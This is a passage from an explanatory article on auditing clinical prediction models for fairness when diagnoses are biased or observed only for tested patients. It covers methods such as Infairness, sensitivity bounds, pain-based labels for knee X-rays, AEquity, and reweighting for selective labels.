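Carriers' HbA1c was 0.9 percentage points lower than other men's, although their glucose was almost the same. They were also 4.1 years older when doctors diagnosed their diabetes (95% interval 0.6 to 7.7) and had 1.37 times the odds of complications such as eye damage (1.01 to 1.86). Neither of the last two results is strong by itself. The age difference among Black men, for example, depends on nine carriers. But we would expect both results if low HbA1c readings delayed diagnosis and treatment.

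An auditor who tested a random sample with HbA1c alone would miss these men again. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance* compared HbA1c with a test that measures glucose after a sugary drink. Among participants with G6PD deficiency, HbA1c identified none of those whose glucose was abnormal on that test. Martin and colleagues note that HbA1c can also overestimate glucose in non-white people without the deficiency. Hu and colleagues counted people as diabetic if either HbA1c or fasting glucose was high, which reduces missed cases but does not correct overestimates.

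Patients' own reports are most useful for conditions that no laboratory test can confirm. A hospital could give every new mother a depression questionnaire, including those who never sought treatment. However, if stigma keeps some women from seeking care, it may also affect their answers.

### Making a few verified labels go further

When verified labels are expensive, an auditor can combine a small random sample of them with the model's scores for everyone else. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* calls its method for this Infairness. To estimate sensitivity, it works as follows:

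1. Experts label a random sample of patients.
2. Within each group, a regression learns how the expert label depends on the model's score and on other facts, such as age and insurance.
3. The regression gives each unlabelled patient a probability *m* of having the condition.
4. The auditor estimates the group's sensitivity from these probabilities:

*sensitivity = sum of m over flagged patients / sum of m over all patients*

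As long as the regression includes the score and whether the model flagged the patient, the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, even if the regression has the wrong form. An earlier method relied on a more rigid formula. In one simulation where that formula was wrong, the method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With more labels, that rate fell below 40% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

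The researchers applied Infairness to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. They had expert labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. They found no statistically significant difference in the model's sensitivity between white and non-white patients. Infairness needed at least 43.5% fewer labels than an equally precise audit using only labelled patients. With a similar reduction, the audit in the example could use about 240 tests instead of 425.

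The method depends on choosing the labelled patients at random. Sampling a fixed number at random from each group also works, but if reviewers choose patients for other reasons, the auditor must correct for that choice. The expert labels can also share the records' bias. If a clinician never noticed a patient's depression, it won't appear in the discharge summary, and the regression will learn that similar patients are healthy.

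### Looking for disagreement without verified labels

Parikh and colleagues audit image-segmentation labels without needing verified labels. They look for pixels where a model confidently disagrees with the recorded outlines. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average probability the model gives that class across all pixels recorded as that class.

The audit also measures how much larger or smaller the recorded outline is than the one the model predicts. When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines in photographs of faces, this measure correctly showed that the outlines were too small. The net shortfall was 6.1% of the combined area of the recorded and predicted outlines.

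When the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the training data still included many correct examples for women, so the altered ones stood out. When they shrank every woman's outline, the model had no correct examples for women. It learned to draw smaller outlines for them, which matched most of the wrong labels. The measured shortfall fell to 2.9%, although twice as many labels were wrong.

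The same could happen with diagnoses. If doctors miss a disease in a random half of the women who have it, the undiagnosed women will resemble the diagnosed ones, and a model may give them high scores. But if doctors always miss it in women with a particular set of symptoms, a model will not associate those symptoms with the disease in women, and its scores will match the wrong labels. Agreement between a model and its labels is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

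### When no outside evidence is available

An auditor who can't get outside evidence can still work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change the audit's conclusion. Suppose another model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in both groups, 144 of 180 in A and 96 of 120 in B. The hospital accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the groups. The auditor assumes that A's records are complete and tries different values for the share of B's cases that doctors missed.

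The result depends on how many of these hidden cases the model happens to flag. Sensitivity in B is lowest if it flags none of them and highest if it flags them all:

*lowest = diagnosed cases flagged / (diagnosed + hidden cases)*

*highest = (diagnosed cases flagged + hidden cases) / (diagnosed + hidden cases)*

| Share of B's cases missed by doctors | Hidden cases | Lowest sensitivity in B | Highest sensitivity in B |
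|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 12.5% | 17 | 70% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 40 | 60% | 85% |
| 40% | 80 | 48% | 88% |

If doctors miss more than 12.5% of the cases in B, the auditor can no longer rule out a gap of more than 10 points, and the verdict could change. The auditor should report this 12.5% threshold and compare it with what is known about how often the disease goes undiagnosed. In the United States, most patients with kidney disease in the laboratory data had no diagnosis, so equal recorded sensitivity would be little reassurance.

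These limits, restated here in terms of sensitivity, come from Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They used criminal justice data, in which the recorded label is a new arrest and the true outcome is a new offence. They assumed that the arrest records of Black defendants were complete and that a share *α* of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

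In one dataset, scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, appeared calibrated by race when the researchers compared them with arrests. That finding could change if *α* was 4%, depending on which white defendants were the hidden reoffenders. If *α* was about 7%, it could change regardless of which defendants they were. In a separate test that compared the groups at each score level, 20 hidden reoffenders at a single level were enough to change the result.

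The other dataset comes from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. The researchers used it to build a tool that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of arrest. If 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest, the tool could have been calibrated for actual offences. The method can therefore cast doubt on a finding of bias as well as a finding of fairness.

#### Wider tools and narrower bounds

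In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built a more general tool. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the data arose and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels or missing people. Software then searches for the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. The tool reproduced the COMPAS limits. On a dataset often used in fairness research, allowing 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people raised the largest possible gap in error rates to its maximum. Across 14 datasets, comparisons of selection rates were the least sensitive to bias, and comparisons of predictive value were the most sensitive.

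These wide limits allow for the worst case, and further assumptions can narrow them. If we assume that hidden cases in B resemble the diagnosed ones, the model flags 80% of them too, and the gap is zero however many cases doctors missed. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible. Assuming that hidden cases resemble diagnosed ones would be risky for kidney disease, because doctors miss milder cases more often and a model would probably give those patients lower scores.

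*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) uses a similar assumption to compare how common a condition is in two groups when many cases go unrecorded. It assumes that recorded cases are real, that every case within a group is equally likely to be recorded, and that the same symptoms mean the same risk in both groups. Suppose 18% of patients with certain symptoms have a diagnosis in A and 12% in B. Under these assumptions, a case is 1.5 times as likely to be recorded in A. That would fully explain the original gap of 180 diagnoses to 120, so the two groups would be equally ill. This conclusion would be wrong if the symptoms meant a higher risk in A.

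Other researchers narrow the range with additional data. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) used records from before a treatment became available to estimate patients' risk without it. They used those estimates to calculate limits on how often high-risk patients in each group later received the treatment. For the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid, they found a racial inequity that unmeasured factors could explain only if those factors were stronger than important measured ones. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how badly a model could perform in the full population. In its simulations with a complex selection process, simpler methods produced a valid upper limit only half the time.

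Sometimes an auditor can reject a model without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between two groups. It gives a test of whether the current model could be one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness under any possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, the paper's method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Because equal selection rates can be the wrong goal, this result is more useful for comparing models than for showing that a model finds ill patients equally well in both groups.

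## Choosing a different outcome to predict

A developer who finds that a label is biased can train the model on a different outcome, as the 2019 researchers did when they replaced cost with chronic conditions. Every replacement has faults of its own, so the developer needs to compare several candidates. Four questions help:

1. How close is the outcome to what the decision is for?
2. How much does it depend on access to care and on clinicians' choices?
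3. Do the records contain it for enough patients in every group?
4. Can the model's inputs predict it?

A hospital network that wants to find patients with kidney disease could predict a diagnosis code, the start of dialysis, or two low blood test results. A diagnosis code depends too much on whether a doctor recognised the disease, and dialysis starts too late to guide early testing. Two low results reflect the disease more directly and don't require a doctor's interpretation, but only patients who were tested at least twice can have them. No option is best in every respect, and the choice depends partly on which flaw would do more harm.

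*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical models before hospitals use them, sets stricter conditions for the measure of need in a fairness audit. The measure must not be derived from the training label or the features behind it. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of care. It must also come from a source other than the model's input data. The framework's examples are nurses' acuity scores, triage levels, and deaths after discharge from linked external records. If no available measure meets these conditions, the framework treats the audit as merely informative until the hospital obtains a better measure.

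A developer who changes the label therefore needs another outcome to check the new model against. But the framework's conditions don't require the measure to relate to need in the same way in every group. If nurses rated the same illness as less urgent in Black patients, the triage score could meet every condition and still be biased.

### When several labels are reasonable

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues studied cases where no label is obviously right. They trained separate linear models on the synthetic version of the 2019 care-management records to predict total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Depending on the label, the share of Black patients among the 3% with the highest scores changed by more than 10 percentage points, while the share of each outcome that this 3% accounted for changed by less than 5. The 2019 study found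 a similar pattern.

A hospital doesn't have to choose only one label. It can also combine the three predictions into an index:

*index = w₁ × predicted total cost + w₂ × predicted avoidable cost + w₃ × predicted conditions*

The weights add up to 1. For linear regression, this gives the same result as training one model on the three outcomes combined with those weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3%, and found 5% for total costs, none for avoidable costs and 95% for chronic conditions.

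A search that maximises one group's share may not find the patients with the greatest need. In this case it put almost all the weight on illness, which is easy to defend, but with other candidate outcomes it could favour one that has little to do with need. A hospital should decide which outcomes are acceptable before it looks at how each one changes the selection.

On a smaller subset of the data, the researchers also found that changing the weights changed the selection status of more patients than switching between almost equally accurate models for a single label. Some patients were selected whatever the weights. The hospital can justify giving these patients a place without settling which label is best, and can focus on the patients whose selection depends on the weights.

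### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

The most direct way to reduce a label's dependence on clinicians is to ask patients. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a 2021 study that did this for knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. Radiologists usually grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations, and it may leave out some causes of pain in other groups.

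Black patients in the US report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade the same. The additional pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the knee may be damaged in ways that the grade leaves out. A model trained on radiologists' grades can't help decide between these explanations, because at best it reproduces the grades. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray.

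The researchers used data on 4,172 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Participants had answered questions about how much each knee hurt during activities such as straightening it. Their answers gave each knee a score from 0 to 100, where lower means more pain. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on the remaining 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, to guide it towards medically relevant signs, but they selected the final models by how well those models predicted pain.

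To measure how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity explains, they fitted a regression:

*pain score = constant + b × severity + gap × group*

The gap in this equation is the average difference in pain between Black and other patients with the same severity. If a measure of severity captures the causes of the difference, the gap shrinks.

| Severity measure | Racial gap in pain score | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
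|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | | | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The network's prediction explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did (95% interval 3.2 to 11.8). This could affect who gets a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule of considering surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% when damage was measured by the radiologists' grade to 22% when it was measured by the network's prediction. The total number of knees counted as severely damaged was the same in both cases. The study didn't test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

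#### Is the pain in the knee?

According to slides from the National Academies on the study, if a model can predict pain from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. This is a reasonable defence of using pain reports as a label. People may describe the same pain differently, and stress may make it worse, but a network that receives only the X-ray should be able to learn only what the X-ray shows.

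However, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that a model predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays may take a shortcut by relying on patterns unrelated to the disease. For example, if each clinic's X-rays look slightly different and some clinics' patients have more pain, a network could predict pain partly by recognising the clinic. Dartmouth Health describes an experiment in which models "predicted" from the Osteoarthritis Initiative's knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Predicting something from a knee X-ray therefore doesn't prove that its cause is in the knee.

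The knee researchers had checked for this by training the network on four of the five clinics and testing it on the fifth. On average, the network then explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. Recognising the clinic therefore can't account for most of the result, although it may have contributed to the original 43%.

A harder problem is that the network might recognise a patient's race from the X-ray. Black patients in the data reported more pain, so a network that learned this would predict more pain for them and appear to explain the gap. The researchers showed that the prediction was still related to pain among patients of the same race, income level and education, so the network learned something besides race. This result doesn't show how much of the 43% came from race.

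In another experiment, they trained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn a link between race and pain from comparing Black and white patients. It still explained roughly 20% of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on diverse datasets of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The difference could come from signs of disease that are more common in Black patients or from recognising race. At least part of the gap therefore probably reflects damage that the standard grade misses, though the exact share is uncertain.

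Grote and Keeling also object that the study treats the pain score as the truth without explaining what causes pain to differ between groups, and that nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses. They argue that even if the network were less accurate for white patients, hospitals could still use it as long as clinicians' final decisions were fair. In the test data, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did in every racial, income and education group. But it explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so it would be a poor substitute for asking a patient how much their knee hurts. It is useful instead for measuring damage that could help justify treatment.

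#### Why few models use pain as a label

Hospitals have plenty of X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find, according to the National Academies slides. Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026), in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, reviewed 33 studies that used medical images to predict how the disease would develop. Only two used worsening symptoms alone as the outcome. Fourteen used structural changes in the joint, eight used surgery and nine combined several outcomes.

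Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, compared with 0.79 for symptoms and 0.78 for structural changes, but Gillani and colleagues warn that surgery also reflects access to care. In the pain study's data, the odds of knee surgery were 22% lower for Black patients than for other patients, even though Black patients reported more pain. A developer who chose the label with the best AUC would choose surgery, and the model would learn to give some Black patients lower scores than other patients with the same need.

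All but one of the 33 studies trained their models on Osteoarthritis Initiative data, and only 27% tested them on data from elsewhere. A hospital that wants to use pain as a label would probably have to collect pain scores from its own patients first.

### Comparing how learnable each label is

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a tool that helps choose between labels using a small sample of data. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it. The more the patients in a group vary, the more examples the autoencoder needs to reconstruct their data accurately.

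For the care-management data, the method works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of Black and white patients, 1,024 in total.
2. Use one candidate label, such as total cost, to divide them into high-risk and low-risk patients.
3. Train the autoencoder on samples of increasing size, separately for each race and risk category, and record its error.
4. Fit a curve to the errors and use its curvature to estimate the sample size needed. The AEq value is the base-2 logarithm of this estimate.
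5. Repeat this for the other labels, and choose the one with the smallest difference in AEq between Black and white patients.

The label matters because it determines which patients count as high-risk, even though the autoencoder does not predict it. If Black patients have to be sicker than white patients to reach the same cost, the high-risk patients of each race will have different medical records, and one set may be harder for the autoencoder to learn.

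In the high-risk category, the difference in AEq between the races was 0.47 when total cost was the label (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means the autoencoder needed about 1.4 times as many examples for one race as for the other. The difference was also significant for avoidable costs, but for chronic conditions it was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). AEquity therefore pointed to the label that the 2019 study had found fairest, using a small part of the data.

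In the example that Gulamali and colleagues used to demonstrate the method, low-risk Black and white patients differed under all three labels, though least when the label was chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference may come from too few patients or from more varied patients in one group.

#### What learnability cannot prove

A small difference in AEq doesn't show that a label measures need. If a hospital labeled patients high-risk by tossing a coin, the high-risk Black and white patients would be random samples of their groups. If the two groups' records were equally varied, AEquity would find no difference, even though the label had nothing to do with illness.

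Two groups can also be equally easy for a model to learn even if one is sicker. If every high-risk Black patient had one more condition than a matching white patient, the Black patients' records could still be just as varied, and a model could need just as many examples to learn them. Conversely, one group can be much harder to learn even when the label is correct, because it includes a wider range of ages or diseases.

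The method also doesn't determine what a prediction should be used for. Gulamali and colleagues applied it to death records linked to NHANES and found a difference in AEq of 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so they preferred the five-year label. But a hospital that wants to find patients who need end-of-life care soon can't use a five-year outcome just because its AEq values are closer together. Gulamali and colleagues report that the new label, together with more data from Black patients, reduced the racial gap in AUC by up to 80%. But they compared the result with a model that predicted one-year death, so part of the improvement may come from predicting a different event.

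AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference, and once it finds a distorted label, developers may need new verified labels. It seems most useful for deciding which labels to examine first. Developers should still compare the label they choose with outside evidence, such as laboratory results.

### Outcomes that the inputs cannot show

Even a label that doctors agree on can be a poor choice if the model's inputs don't contain the signs of the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows that such a model can rank patients in the wrong order when it learns only from patients whom doctors chose to test.

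The study concerns acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms clearly, but others can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, but they do this for only a small share of patients.

The researchers used emergency department records from a US hospital to train three models on the ECGs of catheterised patients. The models predicted whether doctors would open or bypass a blocked artery within ten days, and their AUCs among catheterised patients were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits by patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Since nobody had examined these patients' arteries, the researchers checked whether the patients had a major cardiac event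 within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients who had an event tended to get lower scores than those who didn't.

#### How testing creates a false association

Bayes' rule, which describes how new information changes a probability, explains how this can happen. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show, whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors can still suspect it from other signs, such as symptoms or blood tests. For patients with the same ECG:

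*odds of hidden disease if tested = odds in all patients × (share tested among those with hidden disease / share tested among those without it)*

Suppose 10% of patients have hidden disease, whether their ECG looks normal or abnormal. When the ECG looks normal, doctors test few patients unless something else worries them. Suppose they test 90% of those with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Patients with hidden disease are then nine times as likely to be tested, so the odds of hidden disease rise from 1 to 9 among all patients to 1 to 1 among tested patients, a probability of 50%. When the ECG looks abnormal, suppose doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have hidden disease. The probability of hidden disease among tested patients then stays at 10%.

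The table also includes the disease that an ECG does show, which occurs in 20 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs and 200 of 1,000 with abnormal ones.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hidden disease | 100 | 100 |
| Visible disease | 20 | 200 |
| Tested patients | 180 | 900 |
| Ill, among tested patients | 92 (51%) | 270 (30%) |
| Untested patients | 820 | 100 |
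| Ill, among untested patients | 28 (3%) | 30 (30%) |

A model that learns perfectly from the tested patients predicts a 51% risk for those with a normal ECG and a 30% risk for those with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, the real risks are 3% and 30%, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. This happens because, among tested patients, hidden disease is 40 percentage points more common in those with normal ECGs than in those with abnormal ones, while visible disease is only about 19 points less common.

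If the developer trains the model on visible disease alone, the model learns a risk of 1% for a normal ECG and 20% for an abnormal one, which ranks the untested patients correctly. These risks are lower than the patients' total risk because they leave out hidden disease.

The study's simulations showed the same reversal, even with scores that exactly matched the risk among tested patients. When 70% of cases didn't show on the ECG, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38 as doctors relied more on other signs to choose whom to test. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease alone caused the reversal, and reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs didn't prevent it.

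#### Labels that an ECG can show

The researchers then compared different labels using ECGs from 17,016 catheterised patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China. They trained a separate model for each form of the disease and applied the models to the US hospital's patients. The table gives the AUC for each task.

| Training label | Same label, Chongqing | Artery opened or bypassed, catheterised US patients | Cardiac event, untested US patients |
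|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG change (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that change (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |

Unstable angina reduces blood flow to the heart without causing the muscle damage that a troponin test detects, and it can occur without changing the ECG. The model trained to predict unstable angina ranked untested patients in almost the reverse order of their risk. Cardiac events occurred in 34.3% of the patients in the lowest tenth of its scores and 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. For the model trained to predict fully blocked arteries, the share rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest.

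The broad label, any acute coronary syndrome, combined these opposite patterns. Cardiac events were common among patients with the lowest scores and among those with the highest, so the model was hardly better than chance. Yet it had the highest AUC of the five among catheterised US patients. A developer who compared the labels only in tested patients would have chosen this one, even though it was nearly useless for untested patients.

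This comparison within the Chongqing data is the best evidence that the label matters, because the patients and the training method stayed the same. The three models with AUCs below 0.5 came from a different hospital and predicted a procedure, so the label may not explain the whole difference between them and the heart attack models.

The 30-day events are also an imperfect check, because some missed cases cause no event within a month and some events have other causes. Even among catheterised patients, the unstable angina model had an AUC of only 0.402 for cardiac events, so part of its poor result probably comes from judging a model of angina by a different outcome rather than from applying it to untested patients.

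The study shows a general danger of learning from selected patients, but it did not compare patients by race or sex. The same mechanism could harm one group more if that group had more disease that the ECG can't show, or if doctors used different signs to decide which of its members to test. Another study would have to establish whether this happens.

Choosing an outcome that the model can detect from its inputs also has a drawback. A model trained on fully blocked arteries ranks patients more reliably but is not trained to detect unstable angina, so doctors must not treat a low score as a sign that the heart is healthy. To find both conditions, the hospital can add symptoms and blood tests to the inputs and check the new model on patients whom doctors didn't send for catheterisation.

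## Adjusting for patients whose outcomes were never observed

The ECG models ranked tested patients well and untested patients badly. A fairness adjustment can fail in the same way. A developer may find that a model misses ill patients more often in one group and adjust it until the miss rates match among the patients whom doctors tested. The rates can still differ when a hospital uses the model for everyone. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) calls this problem "residual unfairness" and shows which group it harms and how a developer can sometimes correct it.

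### An adjustment that creates a gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 ill patients, 100 with overt signs of a disease and 100 with subtle signs. In A, doctors test 90% of each kind. In B, they test 90% of the patients with overt signs but only 30% of those with subtle signs. A model flags all the patients with overt signs, and no others, for extra care, so it finds half of the ill patients in each group.

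An auditor can count only the ill patients whom doctors tested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested ill patients with overt signs | 90 | 90 |
| Tested ill patients with subtle signs | 90 | 30 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90 / 180 = 50% | 90 / 120 = 75% |
| True sensitivity | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

The model seems to work worse for A, so the developer lowers A's threshold until the model also flags half of A's patients with subtle signs. Measured sensitivity in A rises to 135 out of 180, or 75%, and the model now meets equal opportunity among tested patients. But true sensitivity, which was 50% in both groups before the adjustment, is now 75% in A and still 50% in B.

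This happens because the audit leaves out 70 of B's ill patients with subtle signs, and the model misses all of them. Counting untested patients as healthy would give the same sensitivity figures, because sensitivity depends only on recorded cases.

### The general result

Kallus and Zhou use two variables to describe this situation. The selection variable *Z* is 1 for people whose outcome someone observed, here the tested patients. The variable *T* is 1 for people in the target population, on whom the hospital will use the model. (In the earlier graph of undertesting, *T* stood for the decision to test.)

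The model gives each person a score and flags those above a threshold. To meet equal opportunity, the developer gives each group its own threshold, chosen so that sensitivity is the same in both. Kallus and Zhou measure any remaining unfairness by the inequity of opportunity:

*inequity of opportunity = sensitivity in A − sensitivity in B*

A positive value in the target population means that the model is unfair to B. For each group, let Δ be the difference between true and measured sensitivity at the chosen threshold:

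*Δ = sensitivity in the target population − sensitivity among tested patients*

Proposition 1 of the paper says that once a developer has equalized measured sensitivity,

*true inequity of opportunity = Δ(A) − Δ(B)*

If measured sensitivity is *m* in both groups, subtracting *m* from each group's true sensitivity doesn't change the difference between them. In the example, *m* is 75%, so Δ(A) is 0 and Δ(B) is −25 points, an inequity of 25 points against B. By the same formula, an audit can be badly wrong without making the adjustment unfair, as long as it is wrong by the same amount in both groups.

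### Disparate benefit of the doubt

A developer can't calculate Δ without knowing the true sensitivity. Kallus and Zhou therefore looked for selection patterns that show which group an adjustment will harm. They compared the scores of tested ill patients with those of all ill patients in the same group.

The comparison uses first-order stochastic dominance. One set of scores dominates another if, at every threshold, the share of its scores above the threshold is at least as large as the other set's. In B, the scores of tested ill patients dominate those of all ill patients, because 75% of the tested ill patients have overt signs and therefore high scores, compared with 50% of all ill patients.

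The condition for *strong disparate benefit of the doubt* has two parts:

- In B, the scores of tested ill patients dominate those of all ill patients.
- In A, the scores of all ill patients dominate those of tested ill patients.

The two distributions can be identical in one group, but not in both. Under this condition, no adjustment that equalizes measured sensitivity can put B ahead, and at least one such adjustment puts B behind. The example meets the condition because tested and untested ill patients in A have the same mix of signs.

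The person who made the earlier decision gives the "benefit of the doubt." A doctor gives it by ordering a test for a patient with only subtle signs of illness. In the example, doctors do this far more often for patients in A. A bank gives it by lending to applicants with mediocre credit scores.

The strong condition will often fail because sensible doctors test the patients who look most ill, so tested patients have higher scores than the rest in both groups. A *weak* condition covers this case and requires the shift to be larger in B. More exactly, every value of Δ in A must be higher than every value of Δ in B over some range of thresholds. Any adjustment whose thresholds fall in that range then harms B.

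Suppose doctors test 60% of A's patients with subtle signs instead of 90%. The original model's measured sensitivity is then 60% in A (90 out of 150) and 75% in B. To bring A up to 75%, the developer flags 37.5% of A's patients with subtle signs. True sensitivity becomes about 69% in A and stays at 50% in B. The gap is smaller than before, but sensitivity is still lower in B.

Under both conditions, the harm falls on the group that doctors selected more strictly. Strict selection leaves mostly obvious cases in the data. The model detects these easily, so its measured sensitivity in that group is higher than its true sensitivity, and the developer sees no reason to lower the group's threshold.

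#### Selection without prejudice

The earlier decisions don't have to be prejudiced. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants, half of them from a group with fewer bank accounts and more late payments on average. The bank approved each applicant with a probability equal to their real chance of repaying. Equalizing sensitivity among approved applicants, at any level from 58% to 95%, still left the disadvantaged group behind. (Sensitivity here is the share of applicants who would repay whom the model approves.)

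It can also be hard to guess which group the adjustment will disadvantage. In a set of real credit card records, the researchers hid the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes. Over a range of thresholds, the adjustment then disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When the researchers instead hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustment disadvantaged older people.

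If selection for testing depends only on group membership, the tested patients in each group are a representative sample of that group, so there is no residual unfairness. Suppose doctors tested 90% of patients in A and 30% of patients in B, whatever their signs. The tested ill patients in B would be 30 with overt signs and 30 with subtle signs, so measured sensitivity would correctly be 50%. B's patients would still suffer from the lack of tests, but the audit would not mislead the developer.

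### Weighting the tested patients

A developer can correct the audit by letting each tested patient stand for similar patients whom doctors didn't test:

*weight = 1 / probability of being tested, given features and group*

*weighted sensitivity = total weight of flagged, tested ill patients / total weight of all tested ill patients*

In B, each patient with overt signs has a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each patient with subtle signs has a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The 90 patients with overt signs then count as 100, and so do the 30 with subtle signs. Weighted sensitivity is 100 out of 200, or 50%. The adjusted figure for A is 75%, so the gap is now visible. The developer can use the weighted figures to set new thresholds.

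Kallus and Zhou give a more general weight, for cases where the target population isn't simply everyone in the database:

*weight = probability of being in the target population / probability of having an observed outcome*

Both probabilities depend on a person's features and group. Multiplying every weight in a group by the same number doesn't change the group's sensitivity, because the number cancels out of the formula.

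The calculation depends on what data the hospital has. If it has the features of all its patients and knows whom doctors tested, it can estimate each patient's probability of being tested with a standard method such as logistic regression. If it has records only of tested patients, as in a biopsy register, it needs a second dataset describing the target population, which doesn't have to include outcomes. It can then compare how common each kind of patient is in the two datasets.

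Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the correction for testing with a correction for moving to a new hospital:

*weight = (frequency of this kind of patient at the new hospital / frequency at the old one) × (1 / probability of testing at the old one)*

If patients with subtle signs make up 20% of the old hospital's patients and 40% of the new one's, and the old hospital tested 30% of those patients, each tested patient with subtle signs has a weight of 2 × 3.3, or about 6.7. The method also uses a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors for each kind of patient. In experiments with eICU, a database of intensive care records, the method estimated a model's average error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

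#### What the weights assume

Reweighting assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that among patients in the same group with the same recorded features, those whom doctors tested are as likely to be ill as those they didn't test. Ulichney and Coston point out that developers can't test this assumption directly with the data they have. Developers also can't directly test Ulichney and Coston's assumption that patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.

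Doctors must also test at least some patients of every kind. If they tested nobody in B with subtle signs, measured sensitivity in B would be 100%, and no weight could bring the missing patients back. If they tested very few, the result would depend on those few. A common rule of thumb for how much information a weighted sample contains is:

*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights*

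By this rule, the 120 tested ill patients in B give about as much information as 90 equally weighted ones. If doctors had tested only 5% of the patients with subtle signs, B would have 95 tested ill patients, who would give as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

Small testing probabilities make weighted estimates unstable, which is a practical problem in medicine. Chang and Wiens (2024) note in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that doctors' decisions can follow sharp rules based on symptoms, so a patient's probability of being tested is close to 0 or 1. Their method instead predicts the missing outcomes, as does *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). Like weighting, Chang and Wiens's method provides no information about patients who are never tested.

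De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include every factor behind the decision. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could work well if doctors agree for good reasons, but if they all overlook subtle signs in B, their agreement would add the same bias to the data again.

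#### Which measures selection distorts

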